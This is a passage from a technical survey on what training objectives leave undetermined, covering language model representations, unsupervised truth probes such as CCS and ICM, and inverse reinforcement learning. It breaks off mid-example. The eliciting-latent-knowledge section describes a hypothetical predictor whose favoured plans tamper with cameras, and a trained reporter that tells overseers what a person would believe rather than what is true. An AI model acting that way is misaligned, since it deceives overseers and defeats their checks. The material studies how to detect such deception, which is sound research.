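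The forecast also depends on which of the model's outputs people use. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, train networks to compute U itself at every noise level. Researchers use U to combine models or correct biased samples, which requires the right relative density in each cluster. But at low noise, mixtures with left-hand weights from 0.2 to 0.8 have almost identical slopes, so score matching barely constrains the weights in U there. OuYang and colleagues caution that the problem may persist even when training averages the loss over noise levels. A diffusion model could therefore generate the two kinds of data in the right proportions while its U at low noise implies the wrong ones.

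To fix this, OuYang and colleagues add a task in which the model classifies which noise level a sample came from. The right answer depends on the densities themselves, so it changes with the weights. This task has an exact symmetry of its own, because multiplying the densities at all noise levels by the same function leaves every classification unchanged. But score matching penalises this change, and they prove that only the true densities minimise the two losses together.

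## What next-token prediction fixes in a language model

Most large language models start by learning to predict the next token of a text. With unlimited data, this objective fixes a model's outputs in every context that occurs in training. It does not fix the outputs in other contexts, and it only partly fixes the model's internal activations.

### Common, rare and impossible contexts

Let p(y|x) be the true probability that token y follows context x, q(y|x) the model's probability, and P(x) how often x occurs. The loss on each token is −ln q(y|x). With unlimited data, the average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by

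Σₓ P(x) · KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The excess is therefore zero only if q equals p in every context with P(x) > 0. A context with P(x) = 0 contributes nothing to the sum, so changing the model's predictions there is an exact symmetry of the loss. This is why the loss could not determine how a model trained on balanced strings of "a"s and "b"s would continue "abaa".

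Fine-tuning on worked solutions leaves a similar gap if the demonstrations cover only some of the valid solutions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such demonstrations fit two hypotheses equally well: that other valid solutions exist and that they do not. If the demonstrations cover 40% of the probability of valid solutions, the two hypotheses differ by 1.2 on a scale where 2 means no overlap. Reinforcement learning can close the gap if the model sometimes produces a missing solution and is rewarded for it.

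Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of whole documents, because of the chain rule:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) · p(t₂|t₁) · … · p(tₙ|t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Adding up the probabilities of all documents written in code gives the share of code in the training data. The earlier model treats 90% of documents as code when the true share is 50%. If the complete text always reveals the kind of document, the model's excess loss totals 0.51 nats per document. Over a 1,000-token document, that averages only 0.0005 nats per token, so the error would be hard to notice in the average loss.

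Very rare contexts have almost as little effect on the loss as impossible ones. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier work had shown that a model that perfectly matches a certain kind of training data will learn in context. Reizinger and colleagues construct a second model that differs only in swapping the probabilities of the two likeliest answers after long prompts of this type. It answers those prompts wrongly but has almost the same loss. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 raises the loss by 1.76 nats, but if such a prompt occurs in one document per billion, the average increase is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ nats per document. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a model. Since real language models do learn in context, something other than the loss presumably favours in-context learning.

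Models with identical outputs can respond differently to fine-tuning. To illustrate this, Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which a large transformer could contain an exact copy of a smaller one. Training produced a different solution with the same loss, and after fine-tuning the two solutions differed in accuracy by 10%.

### The linear ambiguity

A language model turns each context x into a vector f(x), its last internal representation, and it has a table with a vector g(y) for each token y. The output depends only on the dot products of these vectors:

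p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Let M be any invertible matrix and M⁻ᵀ the transpose of its inverse. Replacing every f(x) with M f(x) and every g(y) with M⁻ᵀ g(y) changes no output, because

(M f)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀ g) = fᵀ MᵀM⁻ᵀ g = fᵀ g.

For example, suppose two contexts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Let M turn (u, v) into (u + v, v). Then M⁻ᵀ turns a token vector (g1, g2) into (g1, g2 − g1). The context vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, but their dot products with the token vector are still g1 and g2. The loss therefore does not determine the angle between two context vectors, even though people often use that angle to measure how similarly a model represents two texts.

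Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that this is essentially the only ambiguity if the token vectors are varied enough. (Adding the same vector to every g(y) also changes nothing.) The proof uses the log-odds between two tokens:

ln [p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

Two models with the same outputs have the same log-odds. If f(x) has m coordinates, choose m pairs of tokens, and make the differences between their vectors the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) in every context. If both matrices are invertible,

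f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x),

which is the same linear map for all contexts.

The requirement that such pairs exist is called the *diversity condition*, and it requires at least m + 1 tokens. The early language model GPT-2 has more than enough tokens, with about 50,000 of them and vectors with on the order of a thousand coordinates. Roeder and colleagues show that their theorem covers GPT-2, its successor GPT-3 and BERT.

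If a flat boundary separates the French texts from the English ones in one model's vectors, a flat boundary will also separate them in every other model with the same outputs. The coordinates have no fixed meaning. The theorem establishes statistical rather than structural identifiability: it shows that the models' vectors correspond to each other, but not that they contain the true causes of the text. It applies only to the last representation.

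### Linear patterns that all equivalent models share

In many language models, the vector difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, ask whether every model with the same next-token distribution must have such patterns. They drop the diversity condition and allow the models to have different numbers of coordinates.

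Let F be the space that the context vectors span and G the space that the differences between token vectors span, and let P_F and P_G be the projections onto them. The log-odds depend only on fᵀ P_F P_G g, where g is a difference between token vectors. So f(x) affects the output only through its component in the subspace

V = image of P_F P_G,

and token differences matter only through their component in

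W = image of P_G P_F.

For example, if F contains the directions e₁ and e₂ while G contains e₁ and e₃, only e₁ has an effect. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if invertible linear maps connect their V components and their W components and preserve the dot products. The rest of f(x) can vary in any way.

The "all or none" theorem is about questions added to a text. Let s be a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" and q a question such as "What is the written language?" A model represents q linearly on a set of directions Γ if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

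P_Γ f(s followed by q) = P_Γ (A f(s) + a).

In other words, the part of the representation that matters for the answer is a linear function of the representation before anyone asks the question. By the theorem, if one model has this property, every model with the same next-token distribution has it too, on the corresponding directions. The theorem requires that Γ lie inside W and that the directions of f(s) that A uses for the answer lie inside V. Both requirements hold under the diversity condition. So a linear *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can read off the answer in all of these models or in none of them.

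Parallel differences are less secure, because the theory preserves them only within W, but researchers keep finding them in the full space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that the architecture or the training algorithm favours certain members of the equivalence class. If the second explanation is right, the architecture or training algorithm produces a pattern that the loss does not require.

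### When two models are close but not identical

Separately trained models almost never have exactly the same distribution. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching their representations.

In the construction, the context vectors form clusters, and each cluster points towards the vector of its most likely token. The second model has the same clusters in a different order. Lengthening the token vectors makes both models assign a higher probability to the same most likely token, so their distributions converge while the context vectors don't change. The table gives the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of context vectors are linear transformations of each other.

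| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The two models still rank different tokens as second most likely, but this hardly affects the loss once those tokens' probabilities are tiny, so the reordering is a near-symmetry.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. Two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a correlation of only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters in one model, and between the car and horse clusters in the other. However, the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so they are evidence about models with similar losses rather than models with similar predictions. On artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

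A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' *logits*, which are the dot products f(x)·g(y), shifted to average zero in each context. If the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits is small enough, a linear map nearly matches their representations. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if no probability in either model falls below some floor τ, in which case

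(logit distance)² ≤ (4·(ln τ)²/τ) · KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million and the guarantee is useless in practice.

This matters in practice for *distillation*, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's output probabilities, usually by minimizing the KL divergence. In experiments on images, students trained this way lost concepts that a linear probe could recover from the teacher, while students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved them better.

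### Directions that the output layer ignores

The loss does not constrain the components of f(x) that have no effect on the output. In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) describes a model whose internal state has two parts. The output layer uses only the first part and predicts every token as well as possible. The second part takes a random step of average squared size ρ at each token. Some newer methods let a model run for several steps on its own internal state without producing any tokens. If this model does so for H steps, its expected squared error in predicting that state grows to H·ρ, even though its next-token loss is as low as possible. This error does not affect the output, so it would do harm only if something else used the second part.

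The same ambiguity affects *steering vectors*, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 86–94% of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on the output, and concludes that behavioural tests would miss almost any change to a steering vector. That conclusion seems too strong, because a randomly chosen change would still have about 24–37% of its length in the dimensions that do affect the output.

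Directions that the output layer amplifies only weakly can also affect next-token prediction. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) ranked directions in Pythia, a family of open language models, by how strongly the output layer amplifies them, and reports that the weakest matter more than their size suggests. How much of the space counts as "ignored" probably depends on which outputs one measures and how small an effect one treats as zero.

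### When interpretable concepts can be recovered

The linear ambiguity is a problem for anyone who hopes to find human concepts, such as tense or sentiment, in a model's activations. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that hidden concepts z₁, z₂, … generate both the context and the next token. They prove that, approximately,

f(x) ≈ A · [ln p(z₁|x), ln p(z₂|x), …] + b,

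where the brackets contain the log-probability of every value of every concept, and A and b are the same for all contexts. The result needs three assumptions:

- The diversity condition holds.
- The context almost completely determines the concepts.
- Any two next tokens, considered without their context, imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that each token relates to only a few concepts and each concept to many tokens. But "was" and "is" differ in what they imply about tense, and "the" and "und" differ even more in what they imply about language.

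Even if all three assumptions hold, A is unknown, and many choices of A and concepts give the same f(x). This is the mixing problem from factor analysis again, and it is harder here because there may be more concepts than coordinates. Liu and colleagues therefore also assume that only a few concepts are active in any context. In tests on Pythia and two other model families, their method did better than *sparse autoencoders*, the standard tool for extracting concepts. These tests are good evidence that the extracted features are useful, but the sparsity assumption singles out those features, and the next-token loss does not.

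### Which histories a model may merge

The loss constrains which contexts a model can treat alike. If two contexts have the same vector f(x), the output layer gives them the same prediction. Hong shows that merging contexts raises the loss by the average KL divergence between each context's true next-token distribution and the average distribution of the merged group. Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in another, and "no" otherwise. If the two contexts are equally common, merging them makes the model predict "yes" with probability 0.5 in both, which raises the loss by 0.37 nats.

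A model can merge two histories at its last layer without loss if they give the same next-token distribution, but a network that carries a single state forward can merge them without loss only if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. For example, take strings that repeat the pattern "0, 1, random bit" and start at a random point in it. After either "01" or "10", the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose it is 0. The bit after that must be 0 if the string began with "01" and 1 if it began with "10". A network that had merged the two histories would have lost the information it needs to predict that bit.

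Transformers are under less pressure to keep such distinctions, because they can recompute them from earlier tokens. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers keep these distinctions anyway. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. The best possible predictor keeps track of a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Histories with the same belief state give the same probabilities for future tokens.

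One of these processes had three hidden states, and its belief states formed a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's last-layer activations reproduced this fractal, but the fit failed when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

Shai and colleagues' other process is a better test of distinctions that are irrelevant to the next token. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations from all layers. It was missing from the last layer, as expected if the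 transformer drops these distinctions once only the next token matters.

The loss does not require a model to represent the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without doing so. Representations can also differ between layers of one model. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports a different fractal in an intermediate layer, and the belief states only in the final one.

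Storing beliefs jointly or separately can also give the same loss. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent hidden processes whose outputs were combined into a single token. A joint belief about all five takes 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take only 10 and predict equally well. The models stored the beliefs separately, even when they had room for the joint version. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, which leaves little room for differences between histories that predict the same future. This is evidence that the models merged most such histories, which the loss allows but does not require.

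The models were biased toward storing the beliefs separately, even when the processes were not quite independent and doing so made predictions worse. They began with separate beliefs and added dimensions only later in training.

These experiments do not show that transformers use the beliefs to make predictions. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using sequences produced by two interacting agents. A linear map recovered the beliefs about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then replaced the stored belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. The transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied, so it was using the stored belief. The replacement worked less well for some other processes.

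It is less clear how far this applies to models trained on ordinary text. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that such models store variables that change independently in overlapping subspaces, whereas the small transformers used nearly perpendicular ones. The hidden Markov models in the 2024 experiments had at most five hidden states. For natural language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the model has, so the model must drop some distinctions that affect future text, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues leave open which ones.

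## Searching a model's activations for what it takes to be true

Researchers recovered the beliefs of small transformers from their activations by training linear probes on the right answers, which nobody has for questions that people cannot settle. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find what a language model takes to be true without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Other researchers worked out what the method's loss does not determine and then looked for the failures, which makes the method a direct test of prediction from symmetry.

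### Contrast-consistent search

The method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on a rule of logic: of a statement and its negation, exactly one is true. It has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both statements and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "No" statements. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
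4. Train a probe that turns each activation vector φ into a probability p = σ(θ·φ + b) that the statement is true. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only θ and b.

If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements, the loss for one question is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, which the confidence term penalises. After training, the probe's answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

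Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten data sets. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with questions paired with wrong answers. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS still reached 83.8%. CCS seemed able to recover correct answers from a model's activations even when its outputs were wrong.

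### Any yes-or-no feature fits

Changing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. If the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1, the loss stays the same. Because of this symmetry, a probe that detects falsehood fits as well as one that detects truth. Burns and colleagues knew this, and reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate on the test labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the ambiguity goes much further:

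- **Theorem 1.** Let h be any feature of the questions that is 1 for some and 0 for the rest. The probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, and its answers are h.
- **Theorem 2.** Take any probe and any such feature g. On each question where the probe's answer differs from g, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The new probe has the same loss, and its answers are g.

Theorem 1 follows because h + (1 − h) − 1 and the smaller of h and 1 − h are both zero. Theorem 2 needs a symmetrised confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², because the original term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues also used the symmetrised term in their experiments.

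Here is an example with four questions:

| Question | Right answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Animal probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Are spiders insects? | No | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) |

The truth probe answers every question correctly. Flipping its probabilities for spiders and Paris gives the animal probe, which answers "yes" whenever the question is about an animal. For cats, the consistency term is (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01. The smallest of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 is 0.1, so the confidence term is 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 0.02 for every question and both probes.

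Since we can flip each question separately, all 16 possible sets of answers to these four questions have the same loss. For 1,000 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets.

However, the theorems only show that these probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute most of them. A direction that only encodes "this is about an animal" would not be enough, because that feature is the same for both statements in a pair, so p⁺ would equal p⁻. The probe needs a direction that combines the topic with the last word. It must be positive for "Yes" on animal questions and "No" on the others, and negative otherwise. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, cite evidence that language models represent such combinations as separate directions.

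### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether this failure occurs in practice. They compared CCS with two methods that do not use the logic of negation. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, and the other was k-means clustering. They ran each method with 50 random seeds. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and they also used two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5.

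In one experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. All the methods did well until the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means mostly detected the added word instead. The CCS runs split into two groups, and in many runs the probe detected the word with 100% accuracy.

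Real data are unlikely to contain such a feature, so the next experiment inserted an opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review, and the CCS results no longer split into two groups. A T5 model trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only detect whether the last word of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion, and may not represent her beliefs.

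In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was implicit. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other texts. PCA and k-means usually gave the right answer. This result is less well supported than the others, since Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models. They also found a weaker effect when Alice's opinion was explicit.

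Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The symmetry correctly implied that the CCS objective would not favor them. But it did not imply that CCS would pick up Alice's opinion more reliably than a random word, or that with some seeds it would pick up neither "Banana" nor Alice's dislike of companies.

### Why the most prominent feature wins

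Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. The confidence term helps explain why. Suppose the activations for true and false statements lie at +1 and −1 along one direction, and those for matching and not matching Alice's opinion lie at +3 and −3 along another. With θ of length 1 and b = 0, a probe along the truth direction gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.072. A probe along the Alice direction gives 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.002. A longer θ could bring either loss arbitrarily close to zero, but at any given length the loss is lower for the feature whose activations are more spread out.

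Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each term separately with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on five data sets where CCS works well. Complete CCS averaged between 87% and 100% accuracy. Accuracy was still between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, but between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. So the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, contributes surprisingly little. This agrees with Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS and PCA give similar answers.

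When CCS finds the truth, it is probably because truth is prominent in data built from such pairs. Schouten and Bloem found that truth is not prominent in COPA, a natural data set of common-sense questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on COPA, and the most prominent direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones.

The researchers replaced CCS's training with an *eigenproblem*, a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly the two statements in a pair oppose each other along them. The calculation has no random seed, whereas CCS's accuracy on one data set ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the seed. It also shows when several directions fit about equally well. On COPA, the second direction in the ranking gave the right answer 70% of the time. But someone still has to recognise which direction represents truth,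 which the researchers did by reading examples and checking labels.

### Removing the distraction first

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. Their method, *cluster normalisation*, groups pairs with similar activations, then subtracts each cluster's own "Yes" and "No" averages instead of the averages over the whole data set.

For example, suppose one coordinate is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Its average over all "positive" statements is zero, so the usual subtraction leaves it intact. Within the "Banana" cluster, it is +1 for every "positive" statement and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the cluster's two averages removes it. Information about truth remains, because only some of the "positive" statements in each cluster are true.

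The table gives average accuracy on the film reviews for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | With random words | With Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Probe trained on labels | 94% | 85% |

The method assumes that the clusters do not correlate with truth. Laurito and colleagues therefore cluster the average of the two activations in each pair, where truth and falsehood should cancel out. They say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

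Subtracting averages can also remove truth. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". The same should happen if every claim is incorrect. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases on solutions to maths problems. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. But when all were incorrect, they did as well as with a balanced set, or better, contrary to the algebraic argument.

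### Using the model's own sense of what belongs together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with a search for a good set of labels. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

U = α·(mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the terms. To calculate mutual predictability, the method shows a pretrained language model all the labelled examples but one, takes the log-probability that the model gives to the missing label, and adds up the results over all examples.

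They illustrate this with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Logic only requires opposite labels within each pair of opposite claims, so either pair can be flipped without contradiction, as with CCS, and four sets of labels are possible. Mutual predictability favours labelling both honesty and correct code as more harmless, because the pretrained model already associates them with the word "harmless". ICM's objective therefore uses what the model learned in earlier training to choose among the four sets.

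Wen and colleagues then trained language models on the labels ICM found. The table's right-hand column gives the accuracy after training on supplied labels, which were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual human judgements for the third.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
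| Which response is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

These results are impressive for a method without labels, but ICM can only find a concept that is already prominent in the pretrained model. ICM did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It equates the most coherent answers with those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. The methods therefore work to the extent that the true answers are also the ones the model can most easily predict together.

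More coherent answers can be less accurate. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people with different backgrounds would answer survey questions. The researchers then added four human answers for each of the three groups where it did worst, and ran it again. Accuracy for these groups rose substantially, by 33% for Nigeria, while coherence fell.

Canavan and colleagues tested several methods on data where other features are more prominent than truth. They included a prompting method that needs less compute than ICM and that earlier work had found about as accurate, but they did not test ICM itself. They also tested *easy-to-hard* probes, which are trained on labelled easy questions and meant to work on hard ones.

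For a set of political statements, the prompt asked whether each was factually correct. All these methods, except some that combined many PCA directions, gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution, presumably a less prominent feature, usually lowered accuracy by less than two points.

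Canavan and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. They also warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

### What is true and what a human would believe

CCS was one response to a more general problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. People use it to search for plans whose results look good, but some of these plans would tamper with the cameras. The model might contain the information that the cameras had been tampered with, so the aim is to train it to answer questions about what is really happening.

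Training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the model's internal state implies, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. They give different answers only when the cameras mislead people, so they get the same score if the training questions include only cases where the person is right.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into theorems. One of their examples is a model that learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Suppose there are 1,000 programs:

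- If the engineer is wrong about ten of them, in a way that the model can learn to predict, a simulator of the engineer matches all 1,000 labels and an honest model matches 990. Friedl and colleagues prove that the best-scoring model is then always the simulator.
- If the engineer is right about all 1,000, both models match every label. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that is indifferent between equally capable models may then produce the simulator, if the engineer would make mistakes on some other kind of code.

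Removing errors from the labels therefore turns a preference for the wrong model into a tie. The "may" in the second theorem reflects its assumption that nothing else breaks the tie, since real training might favour honesty for other reasons. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method meant to provide such a reason. The method trains a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, with a label for the kind of evaluator to expect, and then prompts it for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method relies on the model extrapolating as intended.

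Another option is to add a term to the objective that only the direct translator should satisfy. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward answers that are sensitive to the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator would ignore much of that state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the evidence, then answers as if that situation were the real one. Its answers vary with the state but are no more honest.

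CCS avoids human labels, but it can still find the human simulator as a feature in the activations, because a person's beliefs also obey the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem with stricter logical tests, because any coherent character's beliefs would pass them. Such tests would rule out "Banana" and "Shed" but not the beliefs of someone who consistently holds a false theory. Farquhar and colleagues report Burns's reply that only a few features would pass, so people could examine them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. They doubt that so few would pass, because predicting internet text requires a model to keep track of what many different groups believe.

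A model's activations may distinguish what the model takes to be true from what a character would believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction separating what people of a character's era believed from what they rejected is nearly at right angles to the direction for truth. The researchers found the truth direction using labelled statements, and they caution that it may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than what the model believes. A search without labels would need another way to choose between the two directions.

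## Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour, much as probes try to infer what a model represents as true from its activations. The agent is often a person, and a machine could then pursue the inferred reward function on that person's behalf. Researchers have worked out in detail which reward functions produce the same behaviour.

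### Shaping a reward without changing behaviour

In the standard setting, an agent moves between *states* by taking *actions*. When it takes action a in state s, it reaches a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities are the *dynamics* of the environment. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, and a *discount* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If the steps of a path have rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the value of the path is

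R₁ + γ·R₂ + γ²·R₃ + …

An *optimal* policy has the highest possible average value.

*Potential shaping* changes the reward without changing which policies are optimal. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, and is zero wherever a path ends. The shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a commuter can walk to work past a café or through a park, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the café, −10 in the park, and 0 at home and at work.

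| | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 2 | 2 + 9 − 0 = 11 |
| Café to work | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Home to park | 4 | 4 − 9 − 0 = −5 |
| Park to work | 5 | 5 + 0 + 10 = 15 |
| Value of the café path | 2 + 0.9·10 = 11 | 11 + 0.9·0 = 11 |
| Value of the park path | 4 + 0.9·5 = 8.5 | −5 + 0.9·15 = 8.5 |

The reward changes at every step, but the value of each path stays the same. Arriving at the café adds 0.9·10 = 9, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9. On any path, the potentials of the states in between cancel in this way, and only −Φ(start) remains. If the potential at home were 3 instead of 0, both paths would lose 3 and the café path would still be better by 2.5.

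People do not always take the best path, so IRL methods often assume they are *noisily rational*. In the most common version, a person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the average value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Shaping lowers Q by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action in state s, so the probabilities do not change. With β = 1, the commuter walks past the café on 92% of days under either reward.

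The two rewards still describe people who value different things. Under R, most of the benefit of the café path comes from the last leg, while under R′ all of it comes from the walk to the café. Watching more commutes would not show which reward is right.

### Rewards that leave out the next state

Many researchers use a simpler reward r(s, a), which depends only on the state and the action. Shaping such a reward has to use the average potential of the next state:

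r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The average depends on the dynamics, so two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment may produce different behaviour in another. Suppose an analyst has learned the shaped reward in this simpler form, so that taking the café road is worth 11 wherever it leads. Roadworks then divert 80% of the people on that road to the park.

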